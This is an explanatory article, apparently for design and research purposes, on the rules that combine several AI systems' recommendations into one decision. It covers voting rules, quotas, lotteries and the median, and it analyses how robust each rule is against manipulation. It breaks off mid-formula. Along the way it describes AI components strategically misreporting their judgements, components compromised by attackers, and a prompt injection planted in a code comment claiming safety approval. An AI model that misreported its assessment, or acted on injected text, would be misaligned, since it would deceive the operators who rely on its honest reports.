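# Manipulation of rules that combine several AI systems' recommendations into one decision

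## How several AI recommendations become one decision

An ensemble of AI systems is a group of systems that all advise on the same question, together with a fixed procedure, called the aggregation rule, that combines their advice into one decision. Each system in the group is called a component system, or component. The advice it submits is its report, which can be a choice, a ranking, a number, a probability or a text. Majority voting and averaging are familiar aggregation rules. Somebody can steer the result under every such rule, but who can do so, and how far, differs considerably between rules.

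Systems that combine recommendations from several AI models are common. Zhao, Wang and Peng (2024), in *An Electoral Approach to Diversify LLM-based Multi-Agent Collective Decision-Making*, surveyed 52 multi-agent language-model systems and found that most either let one designated agent decide or took a simple vote. Later designs vary more. *SALUS* (2026), a method for finding mistakes in database-query benchmarks, weights each agent's verdict by an estimate of its reliability. *EARS* (2026) describes a procedure that keeps a label only when three judge models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all agree on it. Among commercial products, Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) announced a team of agents that search each proposed software change for bugs, check one another's findings and rank the bugs by severity. Anthropic runs it on nearly every change to its own code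 and leaves the approval to a human.

### Why combine systems at all

The usual reason is accuracy, and the argument for it goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785. His jury theorem, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* sets it out, concerns a choice between two answers, one of them correct, which a group settles by majority vote. Suppose that each of *n* voters (*n* odd) is right with the same probability *p*, that *p* is above one half, and that the voters are independent: once the correct answer is fixed, one voter's mistake carries no information about whether another voter is mistaken too. Then the probability of a correct majority is

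$$P = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k},$$

which rises with *n* and approaches 1. Take five independent systems, each right 70% of the time. Exactly three are right with probability 0.309, exactly four with 0.360 and all five with 0.168, so the majority is right about 84% of the time. Eleven such systems would reach 92%. Below one half the effect reverses, and five systems that are each right 40% of the time produce a correct majority only 32% of the time.

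The accuracy gained by voting depends mostly on the systems making independent errors, which AI systems seldom do. If a model is right 70% of the time, a majority vote among five copies that always err together is also right 70% of the time. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) reports that three classifiers built on the same underlying model labelled speakers at council meetings with accuracies of 84.7%, 86.7% and 85.2%, and that their majority vote reached 87.7%. With independent errors, the vote would have reached about 94%, beating the best classifier by seven or eight percentage points instead of one.

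Disagreement within a panel is normal even when the conditions of Condorcet's jury theorem hold. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, derive how often a panel splits with at least two votes on each side. Their formula gives 44% for five independent advisers who are each 70% accurate. A three-to-two vote is therefore weak evidence of tampering, though a single altered report can flip such a vote.

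### Five systems and one software change

A hypothetical company runs driverless carts in a warehouse. Its engineers have rewritten the carts' steering software, and five AI systems, A to E, review the change. The company wants them to recommend a release plan and a top speed for carts that run the new software. The release plan can be to install the software on every cart now ("full"), try it on a few carts first ("staged"), or wait for more tests ("hold").

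| Component | Ranking of plans, best first | Speed limit (km/h) |
|---|---|---|
| A | full, staged, hold | 14 |
| B | full, staged, hold | 10 |
| C | hold, staged, full | 4 |
| D | hold, staged, full | 5 |
| E | staged, hold, full | 7 |

The definitions of the ranking rules and approval voting below follow Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?*, and those of the mean and median follow Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*. If plans tie, the company chooses the one that comes first in the order full, staged, hold. This tie-break is part of the rule, and in this case it determines the result of the plurality vote.

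| Rule | How it works | Result in the case |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Each component votes for its first choice; the most votes win | full 2, hold 2, staged 1: full, on the tie-break |
| Majority with a quota | A plan passes only if a set number of components choose it; otherwise a default applies | quota 3, default hold: no plan has 3 votes, so hold |
| Borda | With three plans, a first place earns 2 points, a second place 1, a third 0 | staged 6, hold 5, full 4: staged |
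| Approval | Each component approves any number of plans; the most approvals win | if each approves its top two: staged 5, hold 3, full 2: staged |
| Instant runoff | The plan with the fewest first places drops out and its ballots pass to their next choice, until one plan remains | staged drops out, E's ballot passes to hold: hold 3, full 2: hold |
| Pairwise majority | Every plan meets every other in a two-way vote; the plan with the most wins is chosen | staged beats full 3–2 and hold 3–2: staged |
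| Weighted vote | As plurality, but some votes count for more | if E counts 3 and the others 1: staged 3, full 2, hold 2: staged |
| Mean | Sum of the reports divided by their number | 40 / 5 = 8 km/h |
| Median | The middle report in ascending order | 4, 5, **7**, 10, 14: 7 km/h |

Even without lying or attacks, the same five rankings can lead to any of the three plans, depending on the rule used to combine them. The pairwise rule in the table is also called Copeland's rule, which gives half a point for a tied contest.

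A quota can be adjusted to require more or fewer yes votes. A quota of five out of five requires unanimity, which makes false approvals rare but lets any one component block a plan. *EARS* uses unanimity because a wrong label would spoil its training data, and suggests a lower threshold where missing a case is the worse error. Weights have a less visible effect. *SALUS* weights each agent's vote by its estimated reliability, and the answer is yes when yes votes make up at least half of the total weight. Two agents with reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 can therefore outvote three agents at 0.5, since their share is 1.7 / 3.2, or 0.53.

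The choice of rule depends partly on what the components report. Dietrich and List point out that plurality needs only a list of options, the median needs values that can be ordered from low to high, and the mean needs a numerical scale on which arithmetic is meaningful. So five risk ratings of "low", "medium" or "high" have a median but no mean. If the components report probabilities, such as the probability that the new software will cause a collision, the common method is a weighted average. *From Debate to Decision* (2026) shows that if component *j* has weight *w* and raises its probability by δ, the group's probability rises by exactly *w*δ. With five equal weights, a component that moves from 0.1 to 0.9 raises the average by 0.16.

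Texts cannot be added together like numbers, so designers handle them in one of two ways. Some split the texts into items and vote on each item. *Ensembling LLMs for AI-Augmented Cybersecurity Software Requirements Generation* (2026) does this with drafts of security requirements, treating each run of a model as a yes or no vote on each candidate requirement. Others use a synthesiser, a further model that reads the components' answers and writes the final one. *BIT.UA at BioASQ 14B* (2026), an entry to a biomedical question-answering contest, replaced its majority vote with a model that either picks the best candidate answer or composes a new one from several. The paper's reason is that voting cannot detect when the evidence fails to support a popular answer. The table shows results worked out by hand for the other rules, but nobody can do this for a synthesiser. Model Council, a feature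 of Microsoft's Copilot assistant, keeps the full answers from GPT and Claude, adds a summary of where they agree and differ, and leaves the decision to the user.

### Terms for steering a decision

A sincere report states what the component judges best or true. A component is pivotal if changing only its report could change the decision. Manipulation here means changing the reports, the set of components, their weights or the list of options to steer the decision. Voting theory often reserves the word for insincere ballots and calls outside interference control or bribery. *Control and Bribery in Voting* (Faliszewski and Rothe, 2016) treats these as two further families of manipulation.

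Under plurality, component E can gain by voting insincerely. If E votes sincerely for "staged", the winner is "full", which E ranks last. If E votes for "hold" instead, "hold" wins by three votes to two, so E is pivotal. C cannot gain by switching to "staged" alone, because that only creates a new tie, which "full" again wins. But if C and D both switch to "staged", it wins with three votes, including E's, and both C and D prefer it to "full". Two or more components that coordinate their reports in this way form a coalition.

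A rule is strategyproof if no component can ever get a result it prefers by reporting insincerely. This must hold for every component, every sincere judgement it might have and every combination of reports from the others. If *s* is component *i*'s sincere report, *r* is any other report it could make, *R* is the other components' reports, *F* is the rule and *u* is how highly *i* rates an outcome, then *u*(*F*(*s*, *R*)) must be at least *u*(*F*(*r*, *R*)) in all cases. A single counterexample, such as E's vote for "hold", shows that plurality is not strategyproof. By a theorem of Gibbard and Satterthwaite, most rules for three or more options aren't either. The condition covers only one component at a time, so a coalition may still be able to manipulate a strategyproof rule.

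The word "sincere" needs some care when applied to an AI system. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues avoid the difficulty in their benchmark by writing the model's true ranking into its prompt, so an evaluator can tell a sincere ballot from an insincere one. A company with five AI reviewers in production has no such ranking to check against. The researchers have so far published the test and its reference scores, but no results for any model.

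### Four sources of manipulation

A component may have its own preference over outcomes. Training or instructions that push its reports towards some results and away from others are enough to create one, even if the system has no inner life. For example, a vendor might tune component A to favour quick releases because customers like them. If A can also work out how its report will affect the decision, it may submit whatever report makes a full release more likely, whether or not that report matches its assessment of the software.

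A component is compromised when an attacker controls its reports, or when it reports in pursuit of an aim that the operator never intended. If somebody steals the access keys to component B, for example, they can make it submit any report, including one that no sensible reviewer would send, and they can save such reports for the one day when they matter.

An attacker may also control only what a component reads. For example, the attacker can write in a comment in the steering software that the safety team has already approved full release. This is a prompt injection, which is text planted in a model's input to change its output. The component still works as its makers built it, and its recommendation honestly reflects what it has read. If all five components read the same file, one comment may reach them all.

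Whoever sets the rule, the list of components or the options can manipulate the decision without a bad report from any component. With the rankings above, a manager who wants "hold" can remove "staged" from the options before a plurality vote. E's vote then goes to "hold", which wins three to two. A manager who has seen the rankings can instead choose the rule that gives the desired result, since plurality selects "full", Borda selects "staged" and instant runoff selects "hold". The manager can also set the weights. If component A has a weight of 5 and each of the others has a weight of 1, A decides every vote alone. *Voting-based Cooperation*, a design guide from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, describes this danger as some agents gaining most of the decision rights.

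### Incentives and worst-case damage

A component with preferences adjusts its reports to the rule. If sincere reporting always serves it best, it has no reason to report anything else, so the designer can use a theory of incentives to look for a strategyproof rule, or for one under which lying rarely helps. The other sources of manipulation do not respond to the rule. A stolen key works the same under every rule, a planted comment misleads a sincere component, and a manager who edits the list of options casts no vote. For these, the designer has to work out how far the decision can move if a given number of reports, inputs or settings take the worst possible values.

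A rule can do well on one of these tests and badly on the other. Suppose the company sets the speed limit at the highest of the five reports, 14 km/h, and each component prefers a limit closer to its own judgement. E prefers 7 but cannot lower the maximum by changing its report, and A prefers 14, which is already the limit. No component gains by misreporting, and Dietrich and List prove this for a family of rules that includes the maximum. But an attacker who controls any one component can raise the limit to 60 by reporting 60.

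Now suppose the company takes the mean and accepts only reports between 0 and 15. One compromised component can then move the limit by at most 15 / 5 = 3 km/h, which the company may find acceptable. But E, whose preferred limit is 7, can respond to a mean of 8 by reporting 2, which brings the mean to exactly 7. Any component whose preferred limit differs from the mean has a similar incentive to exaggerate.

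A single compromised system can remove the advantage that Condorcet's arithmetic gives a majority vote. Suppose an attacker makes one of the five 70% systems always vote for the wrong answer. A correct majority then needs at least three of the remaining four systems to be right, which happens with probability 4 × 0.7³ × 0.3 + 0.7⁴, or about 65%. The panel's accuracy therefore falls from 84% to below the 70% of one honest system.

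Worst-case guarantees of this kind exist for attacks through the input. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) proves that if more than half of an odd number of models would return the same verdict under every alteration the attacker can make, the majority vote will too, whatever the remaining models do. The proof assumes nothing about independence or the models' preferences. It does require a majority that already agrees, and in the warehouse no three components share a first choice.

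## Rules for choosing one option from a list

Suppose instead that the warehouse panel's five reviewers vote only on whether to release the new steering software, and the company releases it if at least *q* of them vote yes. This quota rule is strategyproof for every value of *q*. An extra yes vote can turn a rejection into a release but never the reverse, so no reviewer can gain by voting against its preference.

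### Setting the quota

Strategyproofness does not protect against a component whose vote an attacker controls. In that case, the company has to count votes. Let *n* be the number of components and *f* the number that are compromised.

- Forcing a bad release: every honest component votes no and the compromised ones vote yes. The release fails if *q* is greater than *f*.
- Blocking a good release: every honest component votes yes and the compromised ones vote no. The release still passes if *q* is at most *n* − *f*.

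A safe quota meets both conditions:

$$f < q \le n - f.$$

Such a quota exists only if *n* is at least 2*f* + 1. With five components and one of them compromised, quotas of 2, 3 and 4 are all safe. With two compromised, only a quota of 3 is safe. With three compromised, no quota is safe, because *q* would have to be both above 3 and at most 2.

These conditions assume that the honest components agree. When they don't, the attacker's vote adds to their mistakes, and the three "safe" quotas give very different results. The table below assumes that one of five components always votes for the wrong answer and that the other four are each independently right 70% of the time.

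| Quota | Chance that a bad release passes | Chance that a good release fails |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76% | 8% |
| 3 | 35% | 35% |
| 4 | 8% | 76% |

A company that fears collisions would choose a quota of 4 and lose about three-quarters of its good releases. If it wants a guarantee that also covers *e* mistaken honest components, it can replace *f* with *f* + *e* in the formula. With *f* = 1 and *e* = 1, the only quota that still qualifies is 3.

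*Voting or Consensus?* (2025), a comparison of decision procedures for debating language-model agents, includes thresholds of 50%, 66% and 100%. In a panel of five, these come to three, four and five votes. With a three-vote threshold, two compromised components can neither force a release nor block one. A four-vote threshold stops three compromised components from forcing a release but lets two block one, and unanimity lets any single component block a release.

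The calculation's weak point is that nobody knows *f* in advance. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) notes that the number of compromised agents can grow while a system runs, for example when one infected agent passes a malicious prompt to the next. It also concludes that classical fault-tolerance guarantees do not apply to networks of language-model agents, partly because the agents' outputs vary from run to run. That conclusion is too strong for a plain vote count, because if *f* really is an upper limit, *f* components cannot cast more than *f* votes, however erratically they behave. Variable outputs do weaken the guarantee against blocking, since honest components that answer differently on each run will rarely vote unanimously.

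### Lying with three or more options

With a third option, a component can have a reason to vote against its own judgement. Under plurality, reviewer E did so by voting for "hold" instead of "staged". A lone component that gains this way always does so by making or breaking a tie. It moves its vote from a favourite that cannot win to its second choice. This adds one vote to the second choice and takes none from the leader, so the two must have been level or exactly one vote apart. When one vote is not enough, a coalition must switch together, such as C and D both moving to "staged".

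The Borda rule uses each component's whole ranking, so a component has more ways to misreport. Suppose the carts have a steering fault and five components rank four responses: patch the software, rewrite it, revert to the old version, or wait. The Borda rule gives 3 points to a component's first choice, 2 to its second, 1 to its third and 0 to its last.

| Ballots | Patch | Rewrite | Revert | Wait |
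|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three components: patch, rewrite, revert, wait | 9 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Two components: rewrite, patch, revert, wait | 4 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | **13** | 12 | 5 | 0 |

"Patch" wins by 13 points to 12. If one of the two components that favour "rewrite" instead reports the ranking rewrite, revert, wait, patch, it still gives "rewrite" 3 points, but its points for "patch" drop from 2 to 0. "Rewrite" then wins by 12 to 11. Voting theorists call this tactic burying, which means that a voter ranks the strongest rival to its favourite last, below options it considers worse.

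Burying can backfire when every component does it. If all five bury the main rival to their favorite option in this way, "patch" gets 9 points, "rewrite" 6, "wait" 5 and "revert" 10. The panel reverts to the old software, although every component's true ranking places both patching and rewriting above reverting.

### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

The philosopher Allan Gibbard, in 1973, and the economist Mark Satterthwaite, in 1975, independently proved that no clever scoring scheme can remove this problem. Their theorem concerns rules that meet four conditions:

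- Each component submits a ranking, and the rule accepts every possible ranking.
- The rule returns exactly one option and does not use chance.
- At least three different options can win.
- No component is a dictator, meaning one whose favourite among the possible winners always wins.

Every such rule is open to manipulation. For some set of sincere rankings, at least one component can get a result it prefers by submitting a different ranking.

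The idea of the proof is easiest to see with two components, P and Q. Suppose the rule is strategyproof and P's report is fixed. The options that Q can still make win by changing its own report are Q's menu. The winner must be Q's favourite option on the menu, since otherwise Q could get a better result by misreporting. Four more steps then show that P and Q cannot both influence the result.

1. P's first choice is always on the menu. If *x* can win at all, some pair of reports produces it. When Q submits its half of that pair, P is able to obtain *x*, so a P that ranks *x* first must obtain it by reporting sincerely.
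2. The menu depends only on P's first choice. Suppose two rankings by P both begin with *x*, but only one of them leaves *z* on the menu. If Q ranks *z* first and *x* second, one ranking leads to *z* and the other to *x*. A P whose sincere ranking leads to *z* would submit the other.
3. The menu contains either one option or all of them. Suppose P's first choice is *x*, and the menu contains *y* but not *z*. Let P rank *z* above *y*, and let Q rank *z* first and *y* second. The result is *y*. If P reports *z* as its first choice instead, *z* comes onto the menu, Q picks it, and P is better off.
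4. The menu cannot be short for one first choice and full for another. Suppose reporting *x* first leaves Q with only *x*, while reporting *y* first leaves Q with everything. A P that ranks *y* first, *x* second and *z* third may face a Q that picks *z*. By reporting *x* first, P gets *x*.

So the menu either always contains exactly one option, which makes P the dictator, or always contains every option, which makes Q the dictator. Induction extends the result to any number of components.

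A designer can avoid the theorem's conclusion by relaxing one of its conditions, such as by limiting the choice to two options, giving one component the final say, or choosing at random. If the options lie along a line and every component prefers options closer to its own favourite, many rankings cannot occur, and strategyproof rules without a dictator exist. Even where the theorem applies, it guarantees only that there is at least one set of rankings in which a component gains by lying, and such cases may be rare in practice.

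### Scores, approvals and several rounds

Changing the form of the ballot does not prevent manipulation, because Gibbard's version of the theorem covers any procedure in which each component chooses from a finite set of reports and the reports determine one option without chance. If at least three options can win and no component can force whichever result it likes, then some component will, for some preferences, have no report that is best regardless of what the others report.

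For example, three components use approval voting to choose a plan. One of them ranks full first, staged second and hold third. Ties go to the plan that comes earliest in that order.

| Approvals from the other two | It approves "full" only | It approves "full" and "staged" |
|---|---|---|
| full 1, staged 2, hold 0 | full wins | staged wins |
| full 0, staged 1, hold 2 | hold wins | staged wins |

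Both ballots agree with the component's ranking, so neither is a lie in the ordinary sense. But the component has to predict how the others will vote to determine which ballot gives it the better result.

Under range voting, each component gives every option a score, say from 0 to 100, and the option with the highest total wins. Heitzig and Simmons point out in *Fair and efficient collective decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus* that strategic voters almost never have a reason to give any score other than 0 or 100. A component that gives two options careful scores of 70 and 60 has much less influence on the choice between them than one that gives them 100 and 0.

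A company that breaks a three-way choice into a series of two-way votes can still face manipulation, even though each vote would be strategyproof on its own. Suppose three components rank the plans as follows: full, staged, hold; staged, hold, full; hold, full, staged. The panel first votes between "full" and "staged", and the winner then meets "hold". With sincere votes, "full" wins the first round and loses the second, so the company holds the release. That is the worst result for the first component, which can do better by voting for "staged" in the first round. "Staged" then wins both rounds by two votes to one.

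### How easily components find a profitable lie

Rules differ in how many insincere ballots would benefit a component and in how much the component must know to find one. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues studied the first difference in elections with five voters and three to five options. They took 300 cases in which one voter could gain from an insincere ballot and calculated the chance that a randomly chosen valid ballot would succeed. The chance was 13% under Borda, 19% under approval, 22% under pairwise majority, 27% under plurality and 30% under instant runoff. Because the researchers selected cases in which a voter could gain, the figures do not measure how often such cases arise.

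Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024), in *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, trained over 100,000 neural networks to manipulate eight rules in elections with 5 to 21 voters, giving them only partial information about the other ballots. The networks learned to manipulate Borda well and instant runoff poorly, even though an ideal manipulator with full information gains from manipulating either. This is probably because ranking the strongest rival falsely low is nearly always the right strategy under Borda, whereas a useful lie under instant runoff depends on the exact order in which options are eliminated.

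The two most resistant rules overall were Minimax and Split Cycle. Both choose the option that beats every other in pairwise votes, if there is one. Otherwise, Minimax picks the option whose worst pairwise defeat is smallest, while Split Cycle ignores the narrowest defeat in each cycle.

Hiding each component's report from the others until all have voted helps guard against manipulation, particularly under instant runoff, but does not help much under Borda. It also depends on the components being unable to predict one another's reports, and a component can predict a copy of itself rather well.

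### Hostile ballots under each rule

The relevant measure of a rule's resistance to an attacker with a stolen key is the number of compromised components needed to overturn a unanimous honest group. If every honest component ranks *x* first and *y* second, and the attacker wants *y*, this is the number needed to make the rule choose *y*. Gibbard's notion of a profitable lie does not apply to this attack, because a compromised component has no sincere report to depart from.

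| Rule | *x* is safe if | Compromised components that a panel of five tolerates, with four options |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality, instant runoff, pairwise majority | *n* > 2*f* | 2 |
| Borda with *m* options | *n* > *mf* | 1 |
| Approval, if honest components approve their top two | *f* = 0 | 0 |
| Range voting, if honest scores for *x* and *y* differ by *g* out of 100 | (*n* − *f*)*g* > 100*f* | 2 if *g* is above 66⅔, 1 if *g* is above 25 but no higher than 66⅔, otherwise 0 |

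The Borda condition comes from adding up the points. Each honest ballot gives *x* one point more than *y*, and each compromised ballot gives *y* up to *m* − 1 points more than *x*. So *x* stays ahead only if *n* − *f* > (*m* − 1)*f*, or equivalently *n* > *mf*. With five components and four options, for example, two compromised components can defeat three honest ones that agree completely, because *x* gets 9 points and *y* gets 6 + 6 = 12. Adding an option to the list, even a near-duplicate of an existing one, reduces the share of compromised components that Borda can withstand.

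Under approval voting, if all the honest components approve both *x* and *y*, the two options tie and one hostile ballot decides between them. If the honest components approved only *x*, the plurality condition would apply again, but they could not also support a compromise.

These results favour plurality, instant runoff and pairwise majority when the designer is mainly worried about a compromised component and the honest components usually agree. When the honest components split three ways, as they do in the warehouse, one hostile vote can change the decision under any of these rules.

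### Choosing by lot

The simplest rule that uses chance is the random ballot. Each component submits a ballot with its first choice. The company then draws one ballot at random and adopts the choice on it. In the warehouse, "full" and "hold" would each have a 40% chance and "staged" 20%.

The random ballot is strategyproof. A component's ballot matters only if the company draws it, and then that ballot alone decides the outcome, so the component should name the option it most prefers. Gibbard proved in 1977 that, with three or more options, the random ballot is the only strategyproof rule that treats all components alike and never picks an option when every component prefers some other one.

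Dropping the last of these requirements allows other lotteries. For example, the company could draw two options at random and take a majority vote between them. In the warehouse case, this would give "staged" a two-thirds chance and "hold" one third. But with three options, even a plan that all five reviewers rank first would lose a third of the time, because the draw would leave it out.

An attacker who controls one component in five decides 20% of cases under the random ballot. The chance that the attacker gets at least one decision in ten is

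$$1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 0.89.$$

This may be tolerable for a harmless choice that the company can reverse. For software that could make a cart hit someone, one bad release is enough to cause an injury, and the quota rule would have stopped a lone attacker whenever the honest components agreed. The draw also needs protection, because anyone who can rerun it until the desired ballot comes up needs only five attempts on average.

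The random ballot is also less accurate than voting. For the five independent 70% systems, it lowers the panel's accuracy from 84% to 70%. If one of the five always votes for the wrong answer, the random ballot lowers accuracy from 65% to 56%.

The accuracy a real panel loses under the random ballot depends on how similar its members are. Zhao and colleagues tested the random ballot, which they call "blind dictatorial", on groups of ten agents all running the same model. The agents ranked the answers to multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. With GPT-4, the random ballot scored 75.6% and plurality 82.5%. With Qwen-2-72B, an open model, the scores were 69.7% and 70.0%. When plurality is barely more accurate than a single agent, switching to the random ballot loses little accuracy, although the attacker still has a one-in-five share.

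### Lotteries that reward compromise

The random ballot gives a component no reason to support a good compromise, because naming its favourite is always at least as good. *Efficient democratic decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus* (Heitzig and Simmons, 2020) proposes two lotteries intended to fix this. The paper is written for human groups that want to stop a majority from winning every time.

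Their first method, the Nash Lottery, asks each component *i* to rate every option *x* with a number *r<sub>ix</sub>*. It then chooses the winning probabilities *p<sub>x</sub>* that maximise

$$\sum_i \log\left(\sum_x r_{ix}\, p_x\right).$$

The inner sum is component *i*'s expected rating of the result. The logarithm falls steeply as this rating approaches zero, so the method avoids giving any component an expected rating of zero. Suppose there are two groups of equal size with different favourites but the same second choice, and each group rates the other's favourite at zero. If both groups rate the shared second choice at least half as highly as their favourites, the method chooses it with certainty.

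The second method, MaxParC, short for Maximal Partial Consensus, uses conditional approval. A component that rates an option at 30 promises to approve it if fewer than 30% of all components do *not* approve it. A rating of 100 means "always approve" and 0 means "never". The procedure has three steps:

1. For each option, find the largest group of components whose conditions all hold at once. These components approve the option.
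2. Draw one ballot at random.
3. Among the options that this ballot approves, choose the one with the most approvals overall.

In the warehouse example, suppose every reviewer rates its favourite plan at 100, A to D rate the compromise plan, "staged", at 10, and all other ratings are 0. If all five approve "staged", the share that does not is zero, so every reviewer's condition for approving it is met. "Staged" then has five approvals and wins whichever ballot the company draws. Under the random ballot, it would have had a 20% chance of winning.

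Neither method is fully strategyproof. Heitzig and Simmons show that a voter never gains by rating its favourite below the maximum, but it usually has a reason to misstate its other ratings. Their proofs about strategic voters cover stylised cases. For MaxParC, they assume that each group cares only about its own favourite and the compromise, and that everyone prefers the compromise to a random ballot. If all voters rate the compromise above 0 but no higher than 100/*n*, no group of voters can gain by changing its ballots. There are also worse equilibria, such as one where every voter supports only its favourite and the result is an ordinary random ballot. The Nash Lottery has the same difficulty. In the example of the two equal groups, ratings below half on both sides are also an equilibrium and lead to a coin toss between the favourites.

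A more serious conflict arises when a component is compromised. With five components, each makes up 100/*n* = 20% of the panel. If an attacker makes D rate "staged" at 0, 20% of the panel does not approve "staged", so A, B and C, which rated it at 10, withdraw their approval too. Changing one ballot therefore destroys the compromise and returns the result to 40% "full", 40% "hold" and 20% "staged".

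If A, B and C had rated "staged" at 30, their approval would have survived, and "staged" would have had an 80% chance. But then an honest D would gain by withdrawing too, because it would get a 20% chance of "hold", its favourite, and lose little. Raising the ratings makes the compromise more robust but creates an incentive to defect. The compromise can survive even one hostile ballot only if the ratings exceed 100/*n*, the point at which the proof of stability stops applying.

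Both methods also guarantee every group a share of the winning probability equal to its share of the voters. Heitzig and Simmons count this as fairness to minorities. But in a panel of five AI systems, one compromised system can give any option on the list a 20% chance of winning, even if the other four all oppose it. This is no better than the random ballot, and the attacker would again have an 89% chance of winning at least one of ten decisions.

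A rule that Heitzig and Simmons mention in passing reduces this share. It draws ballots until some option has come up twice. If each ballot is put back before the next draw, and a fraction *s* of the ballots names one option while all the rest name another, the first option wins with probability *s*²(3 − 2*s*). A single component in five then gets about 10% instead of the 20% it gets under the random ballot. However, the rule is not strategyproof. By Gibbard's 1977 theorem, only the random ballot is strategyproof, treats all components equally, and never chooses an option that everyone likes less than another.

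Heitzig and Simmons also simulated over 2.5 million group decisions. On a scale where 0% means that a voter's least preferred option wins and 100% that its favourite wins, satisfaction averaged about 67% under plurality, approval, range voting and instant runoff. It averaged 61% under the two new methods, MaxParC and the Nash Lottery, and 57% under the random ballot. The most likely option had an average winning probability of about 65% under MaxParC and 53% under the Nash Lottery, so the outcome still depended heavily on chance. The simulated groups had between 9 and 999 voters with ordinary preferences and no hostile voters, so the figures measure the lotteries' drawbacks in normal use but not their behaviour under attack.

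### Tests with unreliable language models

Zhao and colleagues ran an early test of how these rules behave when some language-model voters fail. Their software, GEDI, applies several voting rules to the same set of rankings. In a panel of ten agents built on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, they replaced agents one at a time with voters that cast random ballots, and measured accuracy on four-option questions.

Most rules kept their accuracy until four of the ten agents were unreliable, after which it fell towards the 25% expected from guessing. Plurality held up better than the researchers expected of such a simple rule. "Informed dictatorial", in which one further agent reads all the ballots and decides, collapsed first. A separate experiment suggests that bad ballots mislead the deciding agent. When it read random ballots instead of real ones, its accuracy on MMLU fell from 64.7% to 36.9% with GPT-3.5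 and from 82.1% to 70.9% with GPT-4.

Random voters are a mild test, however, because their votes spread over all the options. Suppose six honest agents choose among four options, with four voting for the right answer and two for the same wrong one. Four random voters would add about one vote to each option, leaving the right answer ahead by roughly five to three. Four hostile voters would all choose the wrong answer that already has two votes, and it would win six to four.

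The difference is even larger under Borda. Random ballots give every option the same number of points on average, but three hostile agents out of ten can defeat the first choice of seven honest agents that all agree, by 23 points to 21, so a test with random voters cannot reveal this weakness. The experiment also used models from 2024 and earlier, and each panel consisted of copies of one model.

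No one seems to have published a repeat of the replacement test with newer models. *When Agents Disagree* (2026) applies many of the same rules to five agents that choose diagnoses from a list of 49 diseases. It varies the agents' prompts and uses the voting rules as a baseline for its own method.

A closer successor is *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025). "Byzantine" is the engineering term for a component that may behave in any way, including maliciously. The study compares a system in which evaluator agents score every answer with one in which a leader proposes an answer and the others vote on it, under a quota of one half or two thirds.

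The scoring system gave more accurate results than either quota, but the comparison assumes that the leader always proposes an answer just good enough to pass. With ten agents, this is the sixth-best answer under the majority quota and the fourth-best under the two-thirds quota. A competent leader would usually do better, so the result is closer to a worst case than to typical performance. Still, the comparison does show a real limit of quotas. They control only how many agents must accept an answer, so a mediocre answer can pass while a better one never comes to a vote.

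## Rules for settling on a number or a set of linked numbers

When the options are numbers and every component prefers values nearer its own favourite, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem does not apply, and some rules without a dictator are strategyproof. The mean, the most familiar rule, is not strategyproof.

Suppose the warehouse company owns 100 carts and wants to try the new steering software on some of them. Five components each report how many carts the trial should include. Their sincere reports are 10, 12, 14, 16 and 18, so the mean and the median are both 14.

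### Exaggerating under the mean

The component that prefers 18 carts can make the mean of *n* reports equal a target *t* by reporting *nt* − *S*, where *S* is the sum of the other reports. Here it reports 5 × 18 − 52 = 38, and the mean of 10, 12, 14, 16 and 38 is 18. Under the median, reporting 38 has no effect, because 14 is still the middle report.

Keeping the reports secret weakens the incentive but does not remove it. A component without access to *S* cannot hit 18 exactly, but if it predicts that the other reports will be lower, it still has reason to report more than 18. LeGrand, Roden and Cytron accept in *Nonmanipulable collective decision-making for games* that the mean may work well enough when participants know too little about one another to exploit it.

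### Why the median is strategyproof

The proof needs one assumption, that each component's preferences are single-peaked. In *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness*, Jennings, Laraki and colleagues (2021) define this to mean that the component has one favourite value and, of two values on the same side of it, prefers the nearer one. The definition does not specify how the component compares a value that is too low with one that is too high.

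Suppose a component's favourite value is *s* and the median under sincere reporting is *m*, which is above *s*.

- If the component reports some other number no higher than *m*, the middle report is still *m*.
- If it reports a number above *m*, the median stays at *m* or rises, which takes it further from *s*.

The same argument works in reverse when *m* is below *s*, and when *m* equals *s* the component already has its favourite result. So no component gains by misreporting, whatever the others report.

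A coalition also cannot shift the median without leaving at least one member worse off, as Cohensius, Manor and colleagues (2016) note in *Proxy Voting for Better Outcomes*. To raise the median from *m*, at least one member whose favourite value is *m* or less must report a number above *m*, and that member gets a worse result. The protection fails if a vendor controls two components and is willing to make one report against its own judgement, but that component is then compromised and no longer reports in its own interest.

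The proof also fails if preferences have two peaks. Suppose a component rates mixing old and new software on the same floor as dangerous, so it ranks 100 carts first, 10 second and 50 last. If the other four components report 5, 10, 50 and 60, its sincere report of 100 makes the median 50. Reporting 0 instead makes the median 10, which it prefers.

When the number of components is even, there are two middle reports. Their midpoint is commonly used as the result, but El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2021), in *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median*, point out that this is not strategyproof. With sincere reports of 10, 12, 16 and 18, the midpoint is 14. The component that prefers 12 can report 8, which makes 10 and 16 the middle reports and lowers the result to 13. Always taking the lower of the two middle reports removes this incentive to misreport.

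### Moulin's fixed votes

In 1980 the economist Hervé Moulin identified all the rules for a single number that treat components alike and are strategyproof for single-peaked preferences. Each of them takes the median of the components' reports and some extra votes that the designer fixes in advance. On a scale from 0 to 100, the formula that Laraki and Varloot (2021), in *Level-Strategypoof Belief Aggregation and Application to Majority Judgment under Uncertainty*, restate is

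$$F(r_1,\dots,r_n) = \text{median}(r_1,\dots,r_n,\alpha_0,\dots,\alpha_n),$$

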